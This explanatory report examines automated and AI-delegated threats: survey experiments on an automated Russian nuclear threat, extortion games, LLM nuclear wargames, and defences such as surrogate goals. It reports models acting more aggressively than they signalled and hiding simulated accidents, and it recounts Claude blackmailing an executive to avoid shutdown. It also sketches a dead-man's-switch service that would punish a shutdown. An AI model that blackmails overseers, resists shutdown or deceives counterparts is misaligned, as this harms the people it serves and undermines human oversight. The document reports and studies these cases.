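Respondents read that Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, invades Estonia in 2030. Estonia belongs to NATO, so Britain has promised to defend it. Putin then makes one of three threats:

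- **Ambiguous:** He warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and adds that Russia's radar and satellites could detect it. He doesn't mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control:** He says that at the first sign of such an attack, Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries. Putin would make the final decision.
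- **Explicit and automated:** He makes the same threat, but says that Russia's AI systems will launch the weapon automatically if its early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. A computer would make the final decision.

In both explicit versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that Putin has given the order. In the automated one, they also confirm that the system is on.

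To measure how credible the threat was, Schwartz and Horowitz asked respondents how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed Putin's line. They also asked whether respondents would support crossing the line, and how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO did not cross it.

### What the public answered

The first study surveyed 800 UK citizens in September 2023. Each respondent read the ambiguous threat and then one of the explicit ones. Compared with the explicit threat under human control, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use by 12.3 percentage points and the perceived chance of accidental use by over 13 points. With automation, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% without it. Still, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it.

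Mentioning nuclear weapons had its own effect. In the preprint, Schwartz and Horowitz report that 35% of respondents thought nuclear use more likely than not after the ambiguous threat, and 54% supported crossing the line. After an explicit threat of either kind, the figures were 56% and 45%. Explicit threats also made respondents see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to raise defence spending significantly, which could hurt Russia later. Automating an explicit threat didn't measurably increase these effects, perhaps because opinions of Russia were already so poor.

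The second study, conducted in February 2024 with about 1,060 people, removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, since a real automated system might well include an override. Automation still made the threat more credible. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, August 2026) mentions a gain of over 13 points among more than 1,000 citizens, presumably from this study. Opposition to crossing the line was again higher with automation, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

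This doesn't establish Hammond and colleagues' claim that a possible override weakens a threat. The second study's estimate was less precise, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that the effect was smaller than before. None of the three studies tested the claim directly by telling some respondents that Putin could still stop the machine and others that he couldn't.

### What Members of Parliament answered

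The third study surveyed 117 British Members of Parliament (MPs) in October 2024, using the same wording as the second study. Each MP read all three threats, with the two explicit ones in random order.

| | Ambiguous | Explicit, human control | Explicit, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line** | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| **Opposition to crossing it (seven-point scale)** | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
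| **Chance of accidental use** | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to how credible MPs found the threat. The small sample probably doesn't explain this, because the study detected a difference of about 4 points between the ambiguous threat and the explicit one under human control. An effect as large as the one found among the public should have shown up, unless MPs kept their answers similar to appear consistent.

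Yet support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower when the threat was automated, equivalent to ten or eleven of the 117 MPs. If automation made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about 2% of the time. That would be moderately strong evidence from a single test, but Schwartz and Horowitz compared three outcomes, and the simplest correction for multiple comparisons would require a figure below 1.7%.

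The size of the effect also depends on the measure. On the seven-point scale, making the threat explicit moved MPs by 0.39 points, and automating it moved them by another 0.18. The share of MPs who supported crossing the line fell by 13 percentage points between the ambiguous threat and the automated one, and automation accounts for most of that drop. Automation seems to have shifted many MPs slightly, or a few by more, and some of them had been close to changing sides.

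### Why they might yield to a threat they find no more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs were less sure of their estimates for the automated threat, because the technology is new and nobody can reason with a computer. For example, an MP might put the chance of a launch at 39% if Putin decides, but think the chance is equally likely to be 10% or 68% if a computer does. The average is still 39%, so an MP who cared only about the expected loss would treat the two threats alike. The explanation works if MPs dislike not knowing the odds, as people often do.

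The difficulty of reasoning with a computer might also matter in a way the survey didn't measure. If Putin controls the weapons, NATO can make a small attack, see how he reacts and negotiate before the next one. With an automated system, the first missile could trigger a launch. An MP who expected NATO to proceed in steps might therefore be more willing to attack when Putin is in control, even if they thought a launch was equally likely in both cases.

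Schwartz and Horowitz's other explanation is that MPs may have thought backing down from an unprecedented machine would be easier to defend to voters than backing down from another of Putin's threats. If so, automation would help the target's politicians excuse a concession, but it would not make anyone more afraid.

The public's answers are puzzling too, because a mistake that could happen whether or not the target yields gives it no reason to yield. Suppose a respondent thinks that under human control the chance of nuclear use is 50% if NATO crosses the line and 20% if it doesn't. Adding the average effects of automation raises these to about 62% and 33%. Holding back then reduces the risk by 29 points, compared with 30 under human control, so the respondent has slightly less reason to yield.

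Some respondents may have assumed that Russia would switch the machine off once NATO backed down, in which case yielding would also prevent later accidents. By the preprint's estimate, greater credibility accounts for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on willingness to yield. Much of the rest may come from a general fear of the machine, which could fade as people got used to it.

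### How much depends on being told that the system is on

In the survey's scenario, two countries' intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's claim about the system, so respondents didn't have to judge whether he was bluffing. A real government would have to judge that for itself. If people thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system was on, and otherwise treated the threat as under human control, the 12.3-point gain in credibility would shrink to about 3 points.

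In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such a system would be extremely hard to verify. A state would be unlikely to show others its source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. But leaders could stake their reputations on public claims to have one, and spies might find supporting evidence. The claim might also be more plausible from a leader who was losing a war or was known to distrust his own army. They argue that reasonable suspicion alone might make a government consider backing down, but they didn't test how much it would take.

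The results arguably give a leader more reason to pretend to have automated a threat than to automate it. Suppose that Russia values winning at 100 and a launch at −10,000, because of retaliation. A threat under human control that works half the time is worth 50, if Putin can back down without loss when it fails. If automation raises the success rate by 9 points, to 59%, a machine with no override launches in the other 41% of cases, and the threat is worth −4,041 on average. If Putin only pretends to have the machine and people believe him, the threat is worth 59, because he can still back down when it fails.

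The share of MPs who oppose an attack isn't the probability that NATO will hold back, so these numbers are only illustrative. But the gain from automation would have to be far larger to outweigh the harm of a launch every time the threat failed.

A survey also can't reproduce how a government decides. The MPs answered individually, with nothing at stake, while a cabinet would consult its allies and look for ways to help Estonia without triggering the machine. The MPs' opinions of Putin may have affected their answers too. He had accepted enormous losses in Ukraine, which makes his threats more believable, but he had also made nuclear threats there without carrying them out.

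### When people know that the extortionist is a program

Laboratory experiments on extortion involve far smaller stakes, but participants make real choices for money. In Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against either an extortionate opponent or a generous one. The extortionist earned more than each person it played but less than the generous opponent, because people refused to cooperate fully with it even though refusing cost them money.

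Those participants didn't know that their opponents were computer programs. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) told half of their 256 students that they were playing against a program. They also varied the length of the game, with some students playing 60 rounds and others 500. In each round, each player got 3 if both cooperated and 1 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got 0 and the other got 5.

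The extortionate program never cooperated after a round in which the student had defected. After a round in which both had cooperated, it cooperated 69% of the time, and after a round in which only the student had cooperated, it did so 54% of the time. A student who gave in and always cooperated could expect about 1.9 per round, compared with 1 for always defecting. The program would then get about 3.7, so its gain above 1 would be three times the student's.

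The extortionate program earned more than the generous one only when students knew they were playing a computer and had 500 rounds to learn how it behaved. In that case, it averaged 2.94 per round, compared with 2.26 for the generous program, and students' cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. When students didn't know they were playing a program, the generous one earned more in both the short game and the long one.

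Wang and colleagues suggest that people demand less fairness from a machine. The students may also have realised that punishing a program wouldn't change it, which is what someone who delegates a threat hopes the target will think. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no one played against a person they knew was following a fixed rule. It also offers little support for one-time threats, since in the 60-round game, knowing that the opponent was a computer gave extortion no advantage over generosity.

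People don't seem much more willing to accept a bad offer from a computer than from a person. *Agency matters! Social preferences in the three-person ultimatum game* reports an experiment in which a responder could accept or reject a division of money that also affected a third player with no say. Responders accepted 53% of the computer's offers and 52% of people's. When an offer was unfair only to the responder, the median acceptance rate was 29% for the computer's offers and 33% for people's.

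### Bargaining with somebody's AI agent

An AI agent that hasn't visibly committed itself may get worse terms than a person. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT make decisions for some of the 2,905 participants in their main experiment, who kept the resulting earnings. In the ultimatum game, proposers offered an average of 4.81 when a person would respond but 4.53 when ChatGPT would. People also demanded slightly more before accepting an offer from ChatGPT than one from a person, 4.17 instead of 4.12. The lower offers to ChatGPT fit Fershtman and Gneezy's finding that proposers expected a human delegate to settle for less.

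Participants who didn't know whether they were dealing with ChatGPT behaved much as they did toward people. So someone who uses an AI agent for ordinary bargaining may do better to hide it, while someone who uses one to make threats needs the other side to know about it.

In a larger group, the AI label alone can lower a player's earnings. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people bargained in groups of three over 12 points, which any two of them could agree to divide. Everyone was human, but the screen presented some players to the others as AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". The penalty was similar when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person, although the experiment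 couldn't rule out a modest difference.

*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a survey by March of more than 90 experiments, in which people tended to act more selfishly when computer players were present and could often exploit those players. These results suggest that people don't automatically see a machine as tough. The extortionate program did well because students learned how it responded to defection. Most people facing an unfamiliar AI agent lack that experience and may assume that it will be accommodating.

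Those assumptions can change quickly. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports an experiment in which 234 people played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, most of them against the language model GPT-5.2. Letting them chat with the model before the game raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and people who could chat cooperated with it no less than with another person. But they tended to cooperate with the model unconditionally, whereas their cooperation with people depended on what the other person did. The model started out cooperative and rarely defected first, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have treated a model that made threats.

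Reactions may also differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* compares 604 participants in the United States with 600 in Japan. The Americans cooperated less with AI agents than with people, while the Japanese cooperated with both equally. Schwartz and Horowitz's three samples were all British, so the Japanese or American government might respond differently to the same automated threat.

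## How language models threaten and escalate

In most of the experiments on automated threats, a person faced a machine. Researchers have also had language models play both sides of a crisis, with one model making a threat and another deciding whether to give in.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London ran 21 such crises for *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026. GPT-5.2 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic and Gemini 3 Flash from Google played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. One power had more and better nuclear weapons, while the other had a much larger army.

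In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides acted simultaneously and saw each other's signals only after the turn. They picked from 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. The models read descriptions of these actions but did not see the number assigned to each one. The number was 80 for a full-scale conventional assault, 450 for a nuclear strike on a military target, and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side whose action had the higher number gained territory that turn, and a large enough lead won the game.

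GPT-5.2 and Claude acted roughly as they had signalled about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's signals were reliable at low levels of conflict, but above level 200 it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. In the last turn of one 40-turn game, Claude signalled that it would move nuclear weapons forward but instead threatened the enemy's cities. Surprise of this kind can win territory, but it can't deter opponents because they don't know what to fear.

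Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95% of the games (20 of 21), counting every game that reached level 450 or higher. This may be slightly too high, since levels 850 and 950 are threats against cities and involve no strike. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody used one later in those games, the number with nuclear use could be as low as 17. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases a simulated accident escalated a lesser attack or threat by GPT-5.2.

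News reports differ on what the 95% figure measures. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) gave it as the share of games with nuclear use. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave it as the share with nuclear signalling, which includes merely announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration. In the paper, at least one side used nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95% of games.

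### How often threats worked

Payne counted how often the opponent moved to a lower level in the turn after a threat or a nuclear action.

| What the player did | Cases | Opponent de-escalated next turn |
|---|---|---|
| **Made an explicit conditional threat** | 285 | 27% |
| **Took any nuclear-level action, including signalling** | 268 | 25% |
| **Took an action at level 450 or above** | 28 | 14% |

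The paper's main text gives 18% for the last row, and its appendix gives 14%. In his summary, *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) applies the 25% to tactical nuclear use, but the paper gives it for all nuclear-level actions.

These rates are low, but they don't show that threats had no influence. The paper gives no rate for turns without a threat, so we can't tell whether players would have moved to a lower level on a quarter of turns anyway. The count also suits compellence better than deterrence. Suppose A threatens nuclear retaliation if B uses a nuclear weapon, and B continues its assault with only conventional weapons. B has complied, but A's threat counts as a failure because B's level hasn't fallen.

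GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats and often failed to carry them out, so the overall success rate mostly reflects threats that opponents had learned to discount. Claude made only 34 threats and followed through more often, but its threats worked 29% of the time, barely more than GPT-5.2's 27%. With so few cases, Claude's true rate could plausibly be from about 15% to 45%.

The scoring may help explain why the few successes came from players with a record of acting. Until somebody used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities gained no more territory than a threat against military forces.

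No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic one to surrender. The mildest action any model chose, returning all forces to their positions before the crisis, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to capitulate, or that the models treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

The rules may be a simpler explanation. A player that made a concession lost territory, and players could propose a ceasefire, but a game could not end in a settlement. Some players also received a warning in their instructions that backing down would drive away their allies. Still, a losing player could have surrendered to spare its population, and none did.

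### What deadlines changed

Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, which the models knew. In half of those twelve, one side won well before the deadline. The table leaves out the three games that models played against themselves.

| | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
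| **GPT-5.2** | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. It reached level 450 in all eight of its games with a deadline, but in only one of its six games without one, counting both sides of its game against itself. Its opponents had come to expect restraint. In two games, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's habit of threatening stronger action than it took in its forecasts, shortly before GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini.

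As Payne acknowledges, these games differed in their stories as well as their deadlines. In one scenario with a deadline, players were told that the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, they were told that defeat would end their country's independence. A model that used nuclear weapons in these scenarios was partly following the story it was given. Payne does report that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first of these scenarios, when no deadline was in force, but he doesn't say how many rounds there were.

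The race for rare minerals is more revealing because losing it did not threaten a state's survival. Whoever held more territory after turn 15 would win all the mining rights. On that turn, GPT-5.2 was behind Claude. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that there was "no future turn to recover". It then launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

In the simulation, nobody could retaliate after the final turn, which removed the usual reason not to strike. People often behave worse in the last round of a game for the same reason. A real government would still have had to face the enemy the next day. The result shows that GPT-5.2 would use a nuclear weapon to win under these rules, but it can't show how much of the change came from time pressure and how much from the lack of any later turns.

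### What the simulations can show about brinkmanship

Payne's games resemble brinkmanship in one respect, the risk of accidental escalation. Any nuclear-level action, even signalling, had a 5% to 15% chance of being replaced by an action one to three steps more extreme. But brinkmanship needs a disaster that both sides fear. In these games, an accident moved the side that suffered it higher on the escalation scale, which could only help that side in the contest for territory. The rules treated the result as mutual destruction only if both sides reached 1,000 on the same turn. A losing player therefore had little reason to limit the risk, since under the critical risk formula any risk is worth taking if disaster is no worse than yielding.

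Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and only the affected player learned that its move had been a mistake. Its prompt included an invitation to tell the other side, but no model ever did. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate, and some models tried to take advantage of this. After one of its own accidents, GPT-5.2 reasoned that its opponent might think it was willing to escalate unpredictably. If AI systems handled communications in a real crisis, the same silence about accidents could remove a chance to stop the crisis.

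Payne also argues that high mutual credibility can speed up a conflict. When Claude played itself, each side considered the other highly credible, and they used nuclear weapons by turn 4. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the two sides also found each other highly credible, but they played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. With only one game of each kind, the difference may have more to do with the models than with credibility.

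Gemini's apparent use of Schelling's idea that seeming irrational can be an advantage has a similar problem. Gemini described its "intuitive with bravado" style as a tool it used on purpose, but the phrase comes from the description of the leader it was playing. Payne replies that the models kept their characteristic behaviour whichever state they led, which suggests that the role doesn't explain everything. Still, because the phrase came from the role description, Gemini's explanations are weak evidence that the model worked out the strategy for itself.

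The simulations' largest gap for the argument about delegation is that no player could bind itself. A model could announce what it would do, but it chose again every turn and could always back down. There was also no human who could override it, so the simulations don't test whether removing an override makes a threat more credible. They show how models respond to threats backed only by words and a short record of past behaviour.

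### Why models escalate, and whether newer ones do

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, find the escalation unsurprising. Models learn from the classic books on nuclear strategy, which are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while officials express their doubts in private. If a model is trained on public texts, those texts would contain mostly the exaggeration. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie acknowledge how uncertain such reasoning about models is. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own wargame between two AI-controlled nuclear powers and regard the cause as unknown.

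Panda and Reddie also object to treating such games as evidence about people. Payne had no human players for comparison. An earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. As *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) summarises it, the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers. The same paper notes that all of Payne's games were in English and asks whether a model might show more restraint in another language.

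*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024) tested five models older than these three and found some escalation in all of them, often in patterns that were hard to predict. Those models rarely used nuclear weapons, though the scenarios were different.

Newer models still respond to how a crisis is described. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) put eight of them, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, into a dispute between allies over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the instructions primed them to think about coercion, and much less when they emphasised norms. "Escalation" covered much milder acts than in Payne's games, including hostile statements and economic pressure, so the results don't show whether these models would use nuclear weapons as readily as the models in those games. The results suggest that whoever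 writes an agent's instructions has considerable influence over how threatening it is.

### Agents that can sign contracts or read each other's code

In other experiments, language model agents can commit themselves. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) has agents negotiate and sign contracts, which gives an outside authority a record of what to enforce. Some contracts are formal, which makes them easier for a program to enforce but limits them to the situations their writers thought of. Others are in ordinary language, which can cover more situations but requires someone to interpret it.

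The paper also describes how agents can exploit each other when bargaining. Suppose an agent values an apple as much as ten oranges. If it reveals this, the other side may charge nearly ten. If it pretends to value the apple at only five, it may get a better price. A binding contract makes both sides deliver what they agreed to, but it doesn't correct a price that one of them obtained by lying.

*CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms for sustaining cooperation among language model agents in games where all would gain from cooperating but each is tempted not to. It cites earlier experiments with contracts in the Prisoner's Dilemma and similar games. This research is mainly about promises. A mechanism that increases cooperation could still let one agent take most of the gain, as the husband's lawyer did in the divorce example. To detect this, an experiment has to record how the agents divide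 the gain as well as how often they cooperate.

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, agents that could read each other's programs both cooperated with and deceived each other. Some of the programs the models wrote analysed the opponent's code and adapted to it.

Being able to read a commitment is useful only to an agent that can also understand it. Suppose A's program cooperates unless it finds the word "defect" in B's code. B can rename that instruction, and A will cooperate while B defects. A better analysis would catch this, but B could then write code that is harder to analyse.

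Even agents that understood each other perfectly might not cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues point out that any equilibrium in which players choose definite actions remains one when they choose programs instead, because each player can submit a program that ignores its opponent. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a program that always goes straight and one that always swerves are still an equilibrium in Chicken. Readable programs make a fair agreement possible, but they don't rule out the outcome in which one driver forces the other to swerve.

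### Blackmail

In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, language models made threats without anyone telling them to. In one test, Claude had access to email at a fictional company. Claude learned that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair, so it sent him a message threatening to tell his wife and his superiors. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's post about the tests, *Agentic Misalignment*, in an appendix.

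Anthropic also tested models from other companies. In the tests, at least some models from every major developer it tested acted harmfully, as a disloyal employee might, when they had enough autonomy and their goals were obstructed. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

The blackmail was extortion, and the threat was believable because sending an email is easy and a model that is about to be shut down has little to lose by it. In this respect Claude was more like the ransomware gang, which can carry out its threat without much harm to itself, than the government that would have to start a nuclear war. But Claude had not committed itself to anything. Nothing bound it to send the emails if the executive refused, or to stop making demands if he gave in. He could also have tried to cut off its access to email first.

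A commitment device would change such a case mainly by taking the decision away from the model. If Claude had arranged for an outside service to publish the emails unless Claude checked in every day, shutting the model down would have triggered their publication. To prevent that, the executive would have had to find and stop the service.

### Two agents that can both commit

None of these experiments gives two opposing agents real commitment devices and lets each decide whether and when to use its own. The games with readable programs come closest, because a program plays as written even if its author would later prefer otherwise. But the players exchange programs before play begins, so one side can't bind itself while the other is still deciding.

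Researchers could adapt existing tests to study this. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) includes Chicken among its games. A researcher could let each agent lock its steering wheel, and could vary how long the other agent takes to find out. If the agents decide simultaneously and the payoffs are those used earlier, each agent should lock its wheel about 11% of the time, and about 2% of games should end in a crash. A much higher crash rate would suggest that the agents commit too readily. The agents might also do better than the theory predicts, as people did in Chlaß and Miettinen's bargaining experiment.

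*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a game that could be extended to study promises and threats together. Two agents exchange messages and repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing. Each does best by attacking while the other does nothing, but both prefer peace to attacking each other, like Fearon's gunslingers. In the basic version, neither agent can commit to an action in advance. Researchers could let an agent either give up the option of attacking or commit to attacking unless the other meets a demand, and see which it chooses.

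Either game could also directly test Hammond and colleagues' claim about overrides. Some agents would face an opponent whose commitment nobody can undo, and others would face an opponent whose human owner can still cancel the commitment. If the claim is right, the second group should give way less often.

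## How a target can protect itself

The simplest defence against extortion is a commitment never to give in. In the earlier extortion example, a threatener demands 30 and threatens to do 100 of harm, at a loss of 20 to itself. If the threatener knows beforehand that the target will refuse, it can only back down or lose 20, so it gains nothing by making the threat. The target keeps its 30 and suffers no harm.

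This works only if the threatener learns of the commitment in time and believes it. A program that sends the same demand to thousands of companies may never check their policies. A threatener that has already bound itself can't change course when it learns of the commitment, as in the commitment races described earlier. A threatener may also suspect a bluff, and with these numbers the threat is still worth making if it thinks the target is more than 40% likely to pay.

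In all these cases, the target refuses and loses the full 100. If the target would otherwise certainly have paid 30, a policy of refusing leaves it better off only if the policy fails less than 30% of the time.

A human override weakens a refusal just as it weakens a threat. Once the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, the target's owner would rather pay 30 than lose 100, so if he can still order his agent to pay, the threatener will expect him to. To make the refusal believable, he has to give up the power to pay, and he will then lose the 100 if the threatener has also bound itself.

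Refusing also does little to deter threats that cost almost nothing to make. Suppose a ransomware gang spends 1 on breaking into each company's network and demands 30. The attacks are profitable if more than one victim in thirty pays. If the gang can't tell which companies will refuse to pay, it attacks them as readily as any others. Refusal would deter the gang only if nearly every company refused.

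In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2017), Baumann warned that threateners may punish targets for adopting defences that make threats less profitable, to discourage others from doing the same. He didn't consider this objection decisive, and he thought a firm commitment not to give in might still be valuable. But he proposed a different defence that leaves the threatener no worse off and so gives it less reason to retaliate.

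### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* is an extra goal that a principal gives to an agent so that people who threaten the agent will target something the principal doesn't care about. In Baumann's example, Alice fears that Bob will threaten to kill her unless she gives him money. She changes her own goals so that she cares intensely about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can then threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, he makes the sphere and she stays alive.

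People can't easily change what they care about, but they may be able to choose what an AI agent cares about. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, give a more ordinary example. Alice wants her competitor Bob to leave the local market, and would normally threaten to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob has an AI agent that makes this kind of decision for him. The defence then works as follows:

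1. Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing Alice from burning her own money. The agent must take a threat to burn $100 exactly as seriously as a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertisements.
2. Alice learns about this goal and believes that the agent has it.
3. She threatens to burn $100 unless Bob leaves the market.
4. The agent gives in as often as it would have done if she had threatened to run the advertisements.
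5. If it refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she loses $100 and Bob's business is unharmed.

Suppose that leaving the market would cost Bob $150 and bring Alice $150, that the advertisements would cost Bob $500, and that his agent gives in 60% of the time.

| | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice threatens to run advertisements** | $50 | $290 |
| **Alice threatens to burn money** | $50 | $90 |

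Bob still loses $90 on average because his agent sometimes gives up the market. A surrogate goal removes only the harm that the target suffers when a threat fails. It doesn't stop extortion or keep resources away from extortionists.

### What makes a threatener change its target

Alice will threaten to burn money only if this is at least as good for her as threatening to run advertisements. If Bob's agent takes the threat of burning less seriously than the threat of advertisements, she will go back to threatening advertisements. If it takes burning much more seriously, Bob becomes a more attractive target.

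If the agent treats the two threats identically, Alice has no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that Bob could make his agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats. But if Alice didn't understand the surrogate goal and threatened to run advertisements anyway, the agent would refuse more often and Bob would suffer more harm. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's April 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes making the harmless threat slightly cheaper instead. The agent might respond to a threat to burn $100 as it would to a threat to spend $101 on advertisements. A larger discount could compensate Alice for the risk that the agent won't behave as Bob promised.

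The two threats also have to be about equally easy for the threatener to carry out. Baumann calls a surrogate goal that meets this condition *threatener-neutral*. His platinum sphere example might not meet it, because new mining technology could make platinum cheap, or because death threats are illegal, unlike threats to make spheres.

Burning $100 costs any threatener $100, but the net cost of running $100 of hostile advertisements may vary. Suppose the advertisements would also bring Alice new customers worth $40, so that running them costs her only $60 overall. She would rather threaten to run them than to burn $100. Bob could tell his agent to treat burning $60 like $100 of advertisements, but then a rival who gained no customers from advertising could make an equally strong threat for $60 instead of $100. If Bob doesn't know which kind of rival he faces, he can't set a rate that suits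 both. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem, with only the threatener knowing how much each threat would cost it.

Alice also has to believe that the agent has its new goal. If she doesn't, she threatens to run advertisements and the agent responds as it would have without the surrogate goal, so Bob is no worse off. Bob might be tempted to announce a surrogate goal without giving it to his agent, since he could then ignore threats to burn money. Alice can foresee this too, so she may not believe his announcement.

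The same temptation makes it a problem if Bob can override his agent. Once Alice threatens to burn $100, Bob would like his agent to refuse, because he doesn't care whether she burns her money. But if he can step in, she will expect him to and will threaten to run the advertisements instead. Bob therefore has to let his agent give up something he values to prevent something he doesn't mind. This is another reason to delegate a decision to a machine and give up control over it, in this case to limit the damage from threats.

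An agent that adopts a surrogate goal may have reasons to undo the change. If it really hates platinum spheres, it would want to keep this secret or protect itself with a second surrogate goal. Yudkowsky argued that surrogate goals fail because an agent that has one would want to change its goals again. Baumann replied that the agent could also commit to keeping its new goals. He suggested announcing a surrogate goal before adopting it, or building it into an AI system from the start.

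Finally, the agent shouldn't pursue the surrogate goal when nobody is making a threat. Baumann chose an object so rare that Alice would almost never encounter it by accident. A goal about burning money needs more care, since Bob doesn't want his agent to spend his money campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The agent could object to burning only when somebody does it as a threat, but it would then have to distinguish threats from ordinary trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

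### Safe Pareto improvements

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it makes nobody worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change *safe* if it is certain to make nobody worse off, however the agents would otherwise have played. A person can therefore accept a safe Pareto improvement without predicting what the agents will do.

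In the main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert with oil. Each leaves the decision to a commission of experts, which can send an army to claim the desert or use the army only to defend the country's own territory. In each pair of payoffs below, Aliceland's comes first.

| | Bobbesia claims | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland claims** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
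| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both armies claim the desert, the countries fight a devastating war. Neither government knows how its commission will decide, and even brilliant strategists might end up at war.

The governments could instead tell their commissions not to raise armies. Each commission can either send its country's leader to claim the desert or make no claim. If both leaders claim it, nobody fights and each country gets 1. But the governments tell the commissions to treat this outcome as worth −3 to each country, perhaps by paying them accordingly.

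The commissions now face a game with the same numbers as before, so they should play it the same way. If they would have sent two armies, they now send two leaders, and the countries get 1 each instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as in the original game.

If each commission would have claimed the desert 25% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, they would have clashed one time in sixteen, and the new instructions raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Each country gains 2 on average if the commissions would have clashed half the time, and neither gains nor loses if they would never have clashed.

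The commissions must keep treating a clash as if it were harmful. If they acted on the knowledge that it was harmless, both would always claim the desert, and the argument that they play as before would fail. Each government's instruction must also depend on the other's, because a country with an army can invade a country without one. Aliceland can tell its commission to follow the new rules if Bobbesia has given the same instruction, and to send the army otherwise. This resembles Tennenholtz's programs, which cooperate only with their own copies. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such programs can support any safe Pareto improvement as an equilibrium, provided that the original way of playing gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others could force on that player.

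The requirement that nobody ever ends up worse off rules out some attractive agreements. Suppose two players are equally likely to get 4 and 0 or 0 and 4, so each averages 2. Both would gain on average by agreeing to take 3 each. But this isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because the player who would have got 4 now gets only 3. Safe Pareto improvements reduce the waste from conflict but leave the winner's advantage in place, so the parties don't have to agree on what is fair.

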